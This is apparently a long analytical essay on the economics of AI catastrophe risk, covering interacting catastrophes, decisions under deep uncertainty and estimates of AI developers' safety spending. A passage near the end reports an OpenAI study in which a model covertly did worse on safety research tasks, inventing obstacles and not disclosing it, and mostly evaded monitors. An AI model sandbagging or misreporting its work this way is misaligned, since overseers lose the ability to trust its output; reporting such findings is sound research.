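Separate experts on AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change might each tell a government that averting the catastrophe they study is worth a tenth or more of national income. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2019) puts the value of avoiding major pandemics alone at 10% or more of consumption a year. Adding up such figures can lead to bad decisions, as *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows with a simple example.

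Suppose two catastrophes will each halve consumption at some future date unless people prevent them. Consumption is 1 today. At the future date it will be 1 if people prevent both, ½ if they prevent one, and ¼ if they prevent neither. Welfare at each date is −1 ÷ consumption, so a loss hurts more when people are already poor. If people prevent neither catastrophe, total welfare over the two dates is −1 − 4 = −5.

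Suppose people would give up 40% of consumption, now and in the future, to prevent either one of two catastrophes, but only 60% to prevent both, because the second sacrifice comes out of a smaller income. If preventing each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption, each effort passes the usual test, since its benefit of 40% exceeds its cost.

| Policy | Total welfare |
|---|---|
| Prevent neither | −5.00 |
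| Prevent one | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | −4.73 |

It is best to prevent only one of them, even though the two are identical and each looks worth preventing by itself.

The same problem can arise with many small dangers. In one of Martin and Pindyck's examples, preventing each danger is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%, yet the best policy is to prevent only about 17, however many others remain. With stronger aversion to risk, the number falls to six.

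A government also can't start with the best project and work down the list. In another example, preventing catastrophe A is worth half of consumption and costs a third. Preventing B and preventing C are each worth 37.5% and cost 20%. A is the best choice if people can prevent only one. But the best policy is to prevent B and C and not A, because the cost of A makes everything else harder to afford.

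Other dangers can also make a project more valuable. In the two-catastrophe example, people would pay 40% to prevent one catastrophe, compared with 33% if the other did not exist, because they expect to be poorer and will feel any further loss more. Lethal dangers can have the opposite effect. If a pandemic may kill someone next year, protection from AI in ten years is worth less to that person. Jones could include such risks in the model but considers them too small to change the answer much.

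The interaction between projects matters only when their total cost is large compared with the economy. Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion is little more than a thousandth of what the United States produces in a decade, so a government can judge their programme separately. But it should consider a plan to spend 15.8% of output on AI risk together with plans for all the other large dangers. Martin and Pindyck also find that if welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption, as in Growiec and Prettner's calculations of willingness to pay, the usual test still works for each catastrophe separately.

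### From small risks to large ones

Jones applies the value of a statistical life, which holds only for small risks, to a risk of 1%. That is 100 times the 1-in-10,000 risks that economists often study, so multiplying the value by the risk probably overstates what people would pay to avoid it. The full model partly accounts for this, because each further cut in consumption reduces welfare by more than the last.

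This is less of a problem for Shulman and Thornley. Their programme cuts each American's risk of death by about 1 in 1,800 over a decade, or 1 in 18,000 a year, which is within the range that economists have studied. They can therefore use the official figure without extrapolating far, even though the catastrophe itself would be enormous.

Extinction may also be worse than the same number of separate deaths. A person who pays for a safer car expects their children, friends and country to survive if the car crashes. Extinction would destroy these too, and the value of a statistical life omits most of that loss. Growiec and Prettner add an evolutionary reason to treat the two differently, since a group can replace members who die one at a time but cannot recover if everyone dies together. These points suggest that the official figure is too low for extinction. Nobody has established whether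 they outweigh the limits on what people can afford.

### Other uses of the money

Even a programme that passes a cost-benefit test may not be the best way to save lives, so Shulman and Thornley check theirs against the value health agencies place on a year of life. At $100,000 per quality-adjusted life year, the programme is worth about $412 billion, slightly more than it costs, but at $50,000 it is worth only about half its cost. They argue that the $50,000 figure is outdated and has no principled basis, and that many of the programme's individual measures would pass even at that figure.

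On a fixed budget, clinics that could save an American life for $1 million would still be a better use of the money than the programme, which costs $2.2 million per American life saved. But if the government also counts foreign lives, the programme costs only $80,000 per expected death avoided, because cutting the chance of 5 billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points avoids 5 million expected deaths worldwide. Countries could also share the cost, which would make more expensive measures worthwhile for all of them.

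### The cost of waiting

Jones assumes that AI will arrive whatever happens and asks only how much to spend on making it safer. If the most effective protection is to slow AI down, the cost also includes the benefits that people lose while they wait.

Those benefits could include longer lives. Shulman and Thornley project that 6.45% of Americans alive today will die of other causes within ten years, or roughly 0.65% a year. If advanced AI led to medicines that halved this rate, each year of delay would lower an average person's chance of survival by about 0.3 percentage points, almost as much as the spending in Jones's main case would raise it. In earlier work, Jones found that people could reasonably accept fairly large risks from AI if it greatly reduced deaths from other causes.

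However, most people who die of illness are old, while extinction would kill people of all ages, who have perhaps 40 years left on average. People who survive a delay would also still get the benefits later, whereas nobody would get them after extinction.

The answer also depends heavily on how much people value becoming very rich. With growth of 30% and a discount rate of 3%, Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept a 45% chance of immediate extinction in return for faster growth, if welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption. If the value of extra consumption falls somewhat faster, the planner would accept no more than 0.28%. They prefer the second assumption because it fits most studies of how people treat risk in their own lives. But those studies concern ordinary gambles with money, and nobody has tested whether the same assumption should apply to a choice about humanity's survival.

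### One developer's budget

If a country should spend 1% of its output on reducing the risk from AI, it does not follow that 1% of a developer's budget is enough. Much of the national sum would pay for work outside the company, such as public research, protection against engineered germs and international agreements. Jones suggests that a tax on AI chips might fund safety research, in which case those paying for the research would not have to be those doing it.

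To set a testing budget, the developer needs to know how much the test would reduce the risk. Suppose testing one model costs $50 million. At $10 million per life, cutting the risk of extinction by 1 in a million is worth $3.3 billion to Americans alone, far more than the test costs. Cutting it by only 1 in 100 million is worth $33 million, so the money would be better spent on something else. The test breaks even at a reduction of about 1 in 66 million, and the developer could not determine by experiment whether the actual reduction is larger or smaller than that.

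## Deciding when the probabilities are unknown

A developer still has to set a budget even if it cannot tell whether a test cuts the risk of extinction by 1 in a million or 1 in 100 million. Economists call it deep uncertainty when nobody can state the probabilities with confidence.

Many risks are much easier to handle than AI catastrophe because people have records of how often they occur. An airline, for example, knows roughly how often its engines fail. Expert estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe differ enormously. AI may also cause harms that nobody has thought of yet. The first doctors who used X-rays could not budget for the cancers that would result, because they did not know that X-rays cause cancer.

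### An accident that kills a million people

Suppose the hospital triage system carries a further danger, in which a fault spreads to other hospital software around the world and kills a million people. Experts put the probability anywhere from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000. At $10 million per death, the accident would cost $10 trillion, so the expected loss is:

- 1 in 1,000,000 × $10 trillion = $10 million
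- 1 in 1,000 × $10 trillion = $10 billion

The lower figure would increase the $100 million of expected harm from the hidden defect by 10%, while the higher one is 33 times the system's total benefit. A budget based on expected loss would therefore depend almost entirely on which expert the developer believed.

### Posner's particle collider

The American judge Richard Posner faced the same problem in *Catastrophe* (2004), when he asked whether a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory, near New York, was worth its risks. Some people feared that its collisions could create a "strangelet", a speck of unusual matter that would convert everything it touched into more of the same matter and destroy the Earth. Most physicists thought this almost impossible.

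Posner valued each life at $50,000, multiplied by 6 billion people and doubled the result to allow for future lives. That gave $600 trillion, or about $500 trillion after discounting. With a risk of 1 in 10 million a year for ten years, the expected loss was $500 million. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, repeated the calculation with slightly different numbers:

| | Posner | Johnson |
|---|---|---|
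| Benefits of the research | $2.1 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Cost of building and running the collider | $1.7 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Expected loss from catastrophe | $0.5 billion | $0.18 billion |
| Net result | −$0.1 billion | +$1.1 billion |

Johnson changed only two assumptions, raising the yearly benefit from $250 million to $350 million and lowering the value of a life to $35,000. Posner had admitted that the $250 million figure was arbitrary. Johnson seems to have left out the doubling for future lives, but even with it the collider would have a net benefit of about $950 million.

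The probability matters even more. *The Big One* (Parson, 2007), a review of Posner's book, lists the upper limits that physicists had placed on the risk, partly by reasoning that the Moon has survived billions of years of natural collisions. These limits ran from 1 in 50,000 a year to 1 in 500 billion a year. With Posner's other numbers, they give expected losses from $100 billion down to $10,000. The true risk could be lower than any of these limits.

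The $50,000 is also far below the usual value of a statistical life, which was around $5 million in the studies Posner used. Posner argued that people would pay disproportionately little to avoid extremely small risks. Johnson replies that a death is just as bad however unlikely it was beforehand. Johnson's view seems right for a public decision, and using $5 million would multiply the expected loss by 100.

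Parson still sees some value in the exercise, because it makes people ask what the collider is for and what its dangers are. But a result that changes sign after such small adjustments can't settle whether to build it.

### Forecasts of AI catastrophe

Estimates for AI also vary widely, although much less than the physicists' limits for the collider. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records, estimated risks to humanity. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* gives the results and converts the superforecasters' estimates into dollars. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000.

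| Event caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

Using the superforecasters' estimate, a 1% relative reduction in the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050 is worth $8.4 billion to the United States, at $7 million per life and a 3% discount rate. The experts' estimate of 5% would raise this to about $58 billion. For the risk of extinction by 2050, the same relative reduction is worth $3.4 billion using the superforecasters' estimate and about $125 billion using the experts'.

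These forecasts are four years old, and AI has advanced a lot since. Superforecasters also earned their reputations mostly on questions that resolved within a few years, so their records are little evidence of how well they can forecast 2100. The AI experts know the technology better, but people who consider AI dangerous may be more likely to become experts on its risks.

Surveys tend to give higher numbers. AI Impacts, which ran the poll of AI researchers that Jones used, says in its *FAQ* that the median probability of extinction or something similar was 5% on most versions of the question and 10% on one, so the wording made fairly little difference. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports critics' complaint that such speculation distracts from present harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. That is an argument about priorities, and the probability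 could be 5% even if the critics are right. Among people who lead work on AI safety, estimates of 25% or more are common.

Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of catastrophe. In June 2026, MIT FutureTech published a study in which 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk. They judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe within five years, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The study counted a million deaths, $100 billion of losses or severe damage to democracy or privacy as a catastrophe. The tournament's threshold was about 800 million deaths, so both results could be correct.

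The remaining disagreement is large enough to change how much a country should spend. In the corrected version of Jones's model, spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4% over ten years. If the whole risk fell within those ten years, the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% would justify no spending, while an estimate of 5% would justify spending about 8% of output a year. Jones's simulations drew the risk at random from a range, but somebody still has to choose the range.

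### When expected loss has no limit

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that some catastrophes, unlike the cases so far, have an infinite expected loss. Suppose each time a disaster gets ten times larger, it becomes only five times less likely. Each larger size then adds twice as much to the expected loss as the size before, and the total grows without limit. Statisticians say such a distribution has a fat tail.

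Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, shows how fat tails can arise from ordinary ignorance. The result, which Weitzman called the "dismal theorem", concerns how much people today would give up to have one more unit of consumption in the future. An extra unit is worth more to people who are poor, so the answer depends on how poor a disaster might make them. In outline, the argument goes as follows:

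1. Let *x* be the size of the disaster, so that consumption falls to e^(−*x*) of today's level. If *x* is 1, people keep 37% of their consumption, and if *x* is 5, they keep less than 1%.
2. Under a common assumption about aversion to risk, halving consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable. Its value is then e^(2*x*).
3. If *x* follows a bell curve whose width is known, the probability of a large *x* shrinks even faster than e^(2*x*) grows, so the average is finite.
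4. But people have to estimate the width from past observations, which include few extreme disasters. Allowing for the chance that the true width is larger than it looks makes the probability shrink only like 1/*x*^*m*.
5. However large *m* is, e^(2*x*)/*x*^*m* eventually grows without limit, so the average is infinite.

More observations increase *m*, which makes extreme disasters less likely, but no finite number of observations removes the problem. Taken literally, the result means people should give up almost everything to insure against the worst cases.

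The usual fix is to cap the loss. Weitzman does this by setting a floor on consumption, based on what society would pay to reduce a small risk of its own destruction. That amount implies a value for the whole civilisation, similar to the value of a statistical life. If this value equals 100 years of consumption per person, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption, and if it equals 1,000 years, the floor is about 0.1%.

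The cap makes the answer finite, but the answer still depends heavily on the value chosen for the cap. With the 1,000-year value, Weitzman calculates that people should give up 83% of their consumption to remove a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends civilisation. With the 100-year value, the same formula gives 33%. Nobody knows whether either value is right.

### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, an economist who built some of the first models of the costs of climate change, thinks the theorem needs very special assumptions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he points out that it treats a complete loss of consumption as infinitely bad. Suppose an asteroid might destroy humanity, and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. If losing all consumption is infinitely bad, people should pay even if the chance of an impact is 1 in 10^20, or any smaller chance above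 zero. But real societies accept tiny risks when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

Nordhaus also checked how fat the tail has been in the past, using falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Large falls were fairly common, mostly because of wars and swings in commodity prices. But the frequency of falls dropped quickly enough as their size increased that the average would be infinite only if people were about twice as averse to risk as in Weitzman's example.

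This evidence is less reassuring than it looks. Nordhaus assumes a thinner kind of tail than Weitzman's proof uses, and then estimates how thin it is. National disasters are also a poor guide to a global one, because a ruined country can get food, loans and machinery from other countries.

Nordhaus's best objection is that the theorem doesn't include a policy. Even the worst outcomes don't affect the choice between two plans if nothing can prevent them.

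Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, accepts that a cap removes the infinity but replies that the answer then depends on details of the cap that nobody can justify. The two economists disagree less than this suggests, because Weitzman does not want to abandon cost-benefit analysis and Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, concludes that no universal rule determines when to use it.

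### Three choices for the hospital developer

The accident in the hospital example kills at most a million people, so its expected loss is finite, but the developer still doesn't know its probability. Suppose the developer can buy a safeguard for $100 million that cuts the chance of the accident by 98%. Without the accident, releasing the system is worth $200 million on average, as before. The table shows the average value of each choice, in millions of dollars.

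| Choice | If the chance is 1 in 1,000,000 | If the chance is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Release as it is | 190 | −9,800 |
| Release with the safeguard | 99.8 | −100 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 |

A method for choosing between these also has to handle exaggerated claims. Suppose a consultant tells the developer that the system has a 1-in-a-trillion chance of causing human extinction, which would prevent 10,000 trillion future people from living. At $10 million per life, the expected loss is $100 billion. If that doesn't persuade the developer, the consultant can raise the figure by assuming even more future people. Tiny probabilities of vast harm could therefore justify spending any amount, and many people take that as a reason to ignore such probabilities.

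Weitzman objects to treating small, uncertain probabilities as zero. A 1-in-a-million chance of killing a million people has the same expected loss as one certain death, and a developer that rounded it to zero would err in its own favour.

### Averaging the estimates

The developer could weight each estimate by how much it trusts the expert, and use the weighted average. Buying the safeguard is then the best choice if the higher estimate gets a weight between about 1% and just under 50%. With equal weights, the average is about 1 in 2,000, and buying the safeguard is almost exactly as good as withholding the system.

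Averaging uses all the estimates and also shows what further research would be worth. If the experts are weighted equally, learning which one was right would be worth about $95 million, because the developer could then either release the system as it is or withhold it.

The result depends on the kind of average. The geometric mean of the two estimates (the square root of their product) is about 1 in 32,000, which gives an expected loss of $316 million instead of $5 billion. The ordinary weighted average is right for this decision because expected loss is proportional to probability, but it depends heavily on the highest estimate.

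Experts may also share evidence. Weitzman averaged the upper limits from 22 climate studies, and Nordhaus objected that independent studies should be pooled instead. If one study has 10 observations and another has 10,000, averaging their upper limits gives a figure about 18 times too high. Weitzman replied that the studies used different models and were not repeated measurements of the same thing. AI forecasts seem closer to Weitzman's description. Most forecasters have read the same arguments, so a hundred forecasts of 5% provide much less evidence than a hundred separate experiments.

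Averaging offers little protection against the consultant's extinction claim. Even with a weight of only 1 in 1,000, the claim adds $100 million to the expected loss. The developer could require the weight given to a claim to fall at least as fast as the claimed harm rises. This rule is sensible for claims without evidence, but averaging doesn't require it, so the developer has to adopt it as a matter of judgement.

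### The probability at which the decision changes

Instead of estimating the probability, the developer can work out which probabilities would change its mind. The safeguard costs $100 million and removes 98% of a possible $10 trillion loss, so it pays for itself when:

probability > $100 million ÷ (0.98 × $10 trillion), or about 1 in 98,000

Above 1 in 2,000, the expected loss from the remaining 2% of the risk exceeds the system's value, so the developer should withhold the system. Between these two break-even probabilities, the safeguard is the best choice, so experts who estimate 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 5,000 can agree to use it. If the estimates fall on both sides of a break-even probability, the method at least shows which disagreement affects the decision.

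Posner used a version of this method, called inverse cost-benefit analysis, which divides current spending on a danger by the loss the danger would cause. In Parson's account, Posner put the loss from a two-kilometre asteroid at $3 quadrillion, so spending at the time made sense only if the yearly chance of an impact was about 1 in 800 million. Astronomers estimated the chance at 1 in 250,000, more than 3,000 times higher. The case for spending more was therefore strong, even if their estimate was wrong by a factor of 100.

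The same method was useless for the collider. Parson puts the probability implied by spending on precautions at about 1 in 600 million. Some of the physicists' limits were above that figure and others were below it. The method also doesn't show what extra money would achieve, and a country that spends too little on a danger may still have nothing useful to buy.

The developer can avoid the accident by withholding the system, which costs $200 million, so no safeguard is worth more than that. If the chance of an accident is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $10 billion, but a perfect safeguard is still worth only $200 million. If the chance is 1 in a million, the expected loss is $10 million, and a perfect safeguard is worth the same amount. The most the developer should pay therefore varies by a factor of 20, although the expected loss varies by a factor of 1,000.

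This partly answers the consultant, whose claim could justify stopping the project but not spending more than the project is worth. A government facing a danger it cannot switch off has no such limit.

The break-even calculation also shows how little the consultant knows. For the reduction in extinction risk alone to make the safeguard worth $100 million, it would have to cut the chance of extinction by about 1 in a quadrillion. Nobody could tell whether it did, or whether the extra software made extinction slightly more likely. Without evidence for either, the consultant's claim about extinction gives the developer no reason to choose one plan over another. Evidence of a real mechanism would change that, even if the probability remained small.

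### Minimising the largest regret

Regret, which Gan used to test compute shares under uncertainty, is the difference between what a choice yields and what the best choice would have yielded. The minimax regret rule picks the choice whose largest possible regret is smallest. In the hospital example, the regrets in millions of dollars are:

| Choice | If the chance is 1 in 1,000,000 | If the chance is 1 in 1,000 | Largest regret |
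|---|---|---|---|
| Release as it is | 0 | 9,800 | 9,800 |
| Release with the safeguard | 90.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Withhold | 190 | 0 | 190 |

The rule selects the safeguard, which is not the best choice at either extreme but is never very far from it. This will appeal to a board that must defend its decision later, whichever expert turns out to be right. The developer doesn't need to decide how much to trust each expert, and the rule counts the losses from both excessive caution and an accident.

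However, adding an option that the rule rejects can change which of the other options it recommends. Suppose the developer could abandon the system and spend $100 million on a defence against the accident, which other companies would buy for $250 million if the danger turned out to be large. This option gains $150 million if the chance of an accident is 1 in 1,000 and loses $100 million if it is 1 in a million. Adding it raises the largest regret from the safeguard to $250 million, while the largest regret from withholding the system stays at $190 million. The new option's own largest regret is $290 million, so the rule now recommends withholding the system instead of using the safeguard.

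The rule also depends entirely on the ends of the range. If one more expert says 1 in 100, the safeguard's largest regret becomes $1.9 billion and the rule recommends withholding, however little anyone trusts that expert. This makes the rule especially easy for the consultant to exploit, because once the developer accepts the extinction claim as a serious possibility, its probability no longer affects the recommendation. The developer has to decide beforehand which possibilities are credible enough to include, and that decision brings back most of the difficulty.

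### Precaution

Under the precautionary principle, people should guard against a serious harm even when they can't prove it will happen. In the strictest form of the principle, they compare only the worst outcomes. Releasing the system as it is could lose $9.8 billion on average, releasing it with the safeguard could lose $100 million, and withholding it loses nothing, so the developer should withhold it.

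Withholding the system protects patients from the accident but deprives them of its benefits. If its $300 million benefit consists entirely of lives saved, 30 more people would be expected to die without it. Applying the principle only to the dangers of acting leaves out these deaths. Applying it to the dangers of waiting as well may rule out both options. For example, a second consultant could claim that without the triage system, hospitals will one day fail to stop a plague that ends humanity.

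Johnson describes the same problem in the courts, where people sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a more powerful machine near Geneva. If judges blocked every experiment whose safety they could not assess, anyone with a frightening enough theory could stop scientific research. But if they refused to hear such cases, physicists alone would assess the risks they created. Johnson wants courts to examine how the experts reached their estimate, including whether the underlying theory is well tested, whether the work was careful and whether the experts stand to gain from the answer. A board could ask the same questions about an AI developer's risk estimate.

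Weitzman favours a milder form of precaution, which depends on how much people know about each danger. Genetically modified crops worry Weitzman less than climate change, because countless combinations of genes have already arisen in nature without producing a plant that takes over the world. There is no comparable record of greenhouse gases rising as fast as they are now. On this reasoning, the most advanced AI deserves more precaution than a new crop, because people have very little experience of systems that might outperform them at most tasks.

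For the hospital developer, milder precaution could mean buying the safeguard unless it can show that the chance of the accident is below 1 in 98,000. This shifts the burden of proof, as British safety law does, and still allows a useful system to go ahead. It is also a better answer to the consultant, who would first have to describe a credible way for triage software to cause extinction. Its weakness is that people will disagree about what is credible. A new, poorly understood danger may sound absurd at first, as a nuclear chain reaction did to some physicists in the early 1930s.

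### Harms on nobody's list

All four methods work only for accidents that somebody has already identified. For harms that nobody has thought of, the developer can only buy protection that works against many dangers at once. It could introduce the triage system in a few hospitals first, keep it separate from other software and make sure that staff can return to the old procedure within minutes. Keeping the system separate would help prevent the accident that kills a million people, and might also prevent unforeseen ones.

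The developer can't calculate what a gradual release is worth as protection against unknown dangers, but it can work out how much protection would justify the delay. Suppose a gradual release costs $20 million in delayed benefits and reduces the expected harm from known dangers by $15 million. The developer then has to judge whether the gradual release would also prevent at least $5 million of expected harm from unknown dangers, which is equivalent to half an expected death over 10 million uses.

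## What AI developers spend on safety now

No leading AI developer appears to publish a total for its safety spending. Outsiders have to estimate it from staff numbers, published research, experts' grades and a few figures about compute. The most detailed financial evidence is the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Its headline figures cover revenue, compute and losses, but not safety.

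### Staff, papers and grades

In a March 2026 Bloomberg opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson guessed that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. A large airliner holds perhaps 300 to 500 people. Olson calls the flight comparison a rough estimate, and the number depends on who is counted. An engineer who builds software to monitor a model may work for a product team and not be counted as a safety researcher.

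Headcounts also leave out compute, which is probably the larger expense. If the industry has 400 safety staff who each cost $1 million a year, the total is $400 million a year, while Anthropic alone spent $9.7 billion on research and development in six months. Four hundred people with a fifth of the industry's chips could do far more than 400 who struggle to get any, but the headcount would be the same.

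Published research is an even weaker guide to safety spending. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues estimate that 1% to 3% of AI publications concern safety, but that figure covers the whole field, including universities, and is of little use for judging any one company. Counting a company's own publications does not help much, because companies often publish safety findings and withhold methods that improve their best models. If a company has 10 safety projects and 90 capability projects and publishes nine of each, half of its papers are about safety, although only a tenth of its projects are.

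Counting publications also distorts comparisons between companies. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of work on biology, weather and other sciences, which lowers the share of its publications that are about safety but doesn't show that it neglects safety. Anthropic puts many of its safety findings on a separate website, so counting only the posts on its main research page misses them. A short blog post also counts as much as a year-long experiment.

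The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine companies on their safety practices. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on 37 indicators, and seven experts assigned the grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The highest grade on existential safety, which includes research on keeping control of advanced AI, was a D+.

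These grades are a poor measure of how much a company spends on safety. A company can improve on some indicators almost for free, by signing a public statement or publishing its whistleblowing policy. Others require expensive work, such as trials of whether a model makes people better at dangerous tasks. A company can also lose marks without cutting its spending. The reviewers criticised several leading companies, for example, for weakening their promises to pause development. The institute also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which does bear directly on spending.

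Governments also fund some safety work, though the best-known figures are old. In 2023 the UK gave an initial £100 million to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. Congress allowed the US equivalent up to $10 million for 2024, which would have paid for about four hours of Anthropic's compute in the second quarter of 2026.

### How companies divide their compute

Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in that quarter, its largest operating expense, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). Its compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of the year was $8.945 billion, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

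The split between research and customers is less clear. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that serving customers cost $2.4 billion in the half-year, and describes another $9.7 billion as computing and infrastructure costs for research and development. The $9.7 billion exceeds the total for compute, so it probably includes salaries and other research costs.

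Of the $8.945 billion spent on compute, $2.4 billion went to serving customers, which leaves about $6.5 billion, or 73%, for everything else. In the first half of 2025, the share for everything else was about 56%. Some of this remainder may not be research, since companies sometimes record free use of their products as a marketing cost. But the remainder grew about fivefold in a year, while the cost of serving customers rose 135%.

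The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024. A separate Epoch AI spending breakdown covers Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

| Company | Period | Compute for research and development | Compute for customers | Research share |
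|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax | First nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai | First half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The figures for the Chinese companies come from documents they had to publish before selling shares. Anthropic's figures come from press reports, and Epoch AI calls them somewhat speculative, although the 60% figure fits fairly well with the prospectus.

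These figures don't separate safety research from capability research, but they help show whether capability research or customers should give up compute for more safety work. In Gan's model, a company loses less by taking the compute from capability research whenever that research starts with more than 64% of the total. MiniMax and Z.ai were probably above that level in 2025, and Anthropic probably was in early 2026, even if 5% of its compute already went to safety. OpenAI, which had an even split in 2025, was below it, so the answer for OpenAI depends on how much compute customers will get later.

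The prospectus gives no figure for safety spending, but that is only weak evidence about how much Anthropic spends. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people it affects and the responsible development of AI. A prospectus also has to attract investors, who may not welcome heavy spending on safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the document plays down both the danger from AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

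### Six weeks of delay

Some of those costs would not appear anywhere in the accounts. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continues. Mowshowitz read the October prospectus as suggesting that Anthropic would slow down only together with the rest of the industry. On that reading, the company went further than it had told investors to expect.

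Anthropic's growth gives a rough upper limit on the cost of the delay. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter. If growth continued at that pace and the delay set all of it back by six weeks, revenue would be about 16% lower than without the delay. For a quarter like the third, that is about $2.7 billion, more than six times the hypothetical annual payroll for 400 safety staff.

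The true cost is probably much lower than $2.7 billion, because customers can keep using the existing models, the company can use the idle chips for something else, and much of the revenue may be delayed rather than lost. But even a tenth of that would be a large item in a safety budget, and no count of researchers or papers would include it.

The benefit of the six-week delay is harder to determine. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or one day for every two or three weeks of delay. That looks like a very inefficient way to gain time, though gaining time was not the delay's stated purpose. If the delay leads to better security or a safer model, most of its benefit lies outside this estimate, and nobody has published a measure of that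 benefit.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research, as an experiment. How much research this delays depends on how much the new model would have helped. Two weeks of waiting would lose just under three days' worth of work if the new model made research 20% faster than the old one, and two weeks' worth if it doubled the speed. The same wait therefore loses more work as AI gets better at AI research, which is also when an undetected problem in a new model could do more damage.

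Amodei announced a third restriction, a pause in the general release of new frontier models until Anthropic's filters against misuse improve. The pause has no fixed length, so nobody can say in advance what it will cost.

### When the same compute buys less safety

Even a complete record of spending would not show how much safety research a company gets for its money. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that staff had noticed the company's GPT-6 Astra model abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles during some safety research. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks, some presented as safety research and others as capability research. The model completed about 16% of the graded items when the work was presented as capability research and about 10% when it was presented as safety research, and it did not disclose that it was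 doing worse work.

If results rise in proportion to compute, a safety team with this model would need 1.6 times as much compute as a capability team to complete the same number of items. The problem would not appear in OpenAI's accounts or in the compute logs that Dean and Larsen propose, because the jobs would be real safety research running on the chips the company had promised. The company's own monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

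This could matter a lot for a share rule. In Gan's main example, 14.8% of compute goes to safety throughout. If all of that work suffered the same loss, the company would need to set aside about 23.7% to get the intended effect, and a regulator who saw only the percentage would think the company was doing far more than necessary.

The size of the loss may be quite different, though, for another model or another kind of safety work. OpenAI associated the drop with the model's ethical doubts about the work, and some of the tasks invited such doubts, such as teaching other models to evade monitors. OpenAI says that an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. The gap in GPT-6 Astra grew during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, but OpenAI did not find the exact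 cause.

People can also waste a safety budget, but a company that hands more of its safety research to AI may now lose part of the output without noticing, while its recorded spending rises.

### Against the proposed shares

The table applies three of the proposed shares to Anthropic's spending in the first half of 2026, as given in its prospectus, to show what they would mean in dollars.

| Rule | Total it applies to | Safety spending required in six months |
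|---|---|---|
| 20% of compute | $8.945 billion | $1.8 billion |
| 25% of compute | $8.945 billion | $2.2 billion |
| One third of research and development | $9.7 billion | $3.2 billion |

Salaries alone would fall far short of any of these amounts. If Anthropic employed all 400 of the hypothetical safety staff, they would cost it $200 million in six months, and to comply it would have to spend the remaining billions mostly on compute. A company could spend more on compute without hiring anyone, so a small safety staff does not prove that it spends less than these amounts, but the known figures for safety research give little reason to think that any company spends this much.

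OpenAI's former safety team reportedly received 1% to 2% of the company's compute, despite the company's pledge of 20%. Even if OpenAI had fully kept that pledge, the promised compute would be a small share of what it has today. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, so a fifth of what it had at the end of 2023 would be about 1.2% of what it had two years later.

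OpenAI said in August 2026 that monitoring added about 20% to its compute costs. If monitoring counts as safety spending, this is the largest safety expense any developer has disclosed. The company has committed to spending roughly $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Adding 20% makes monitoring a sixth of the total, which would be more than $8 billion if it held for a whole year.

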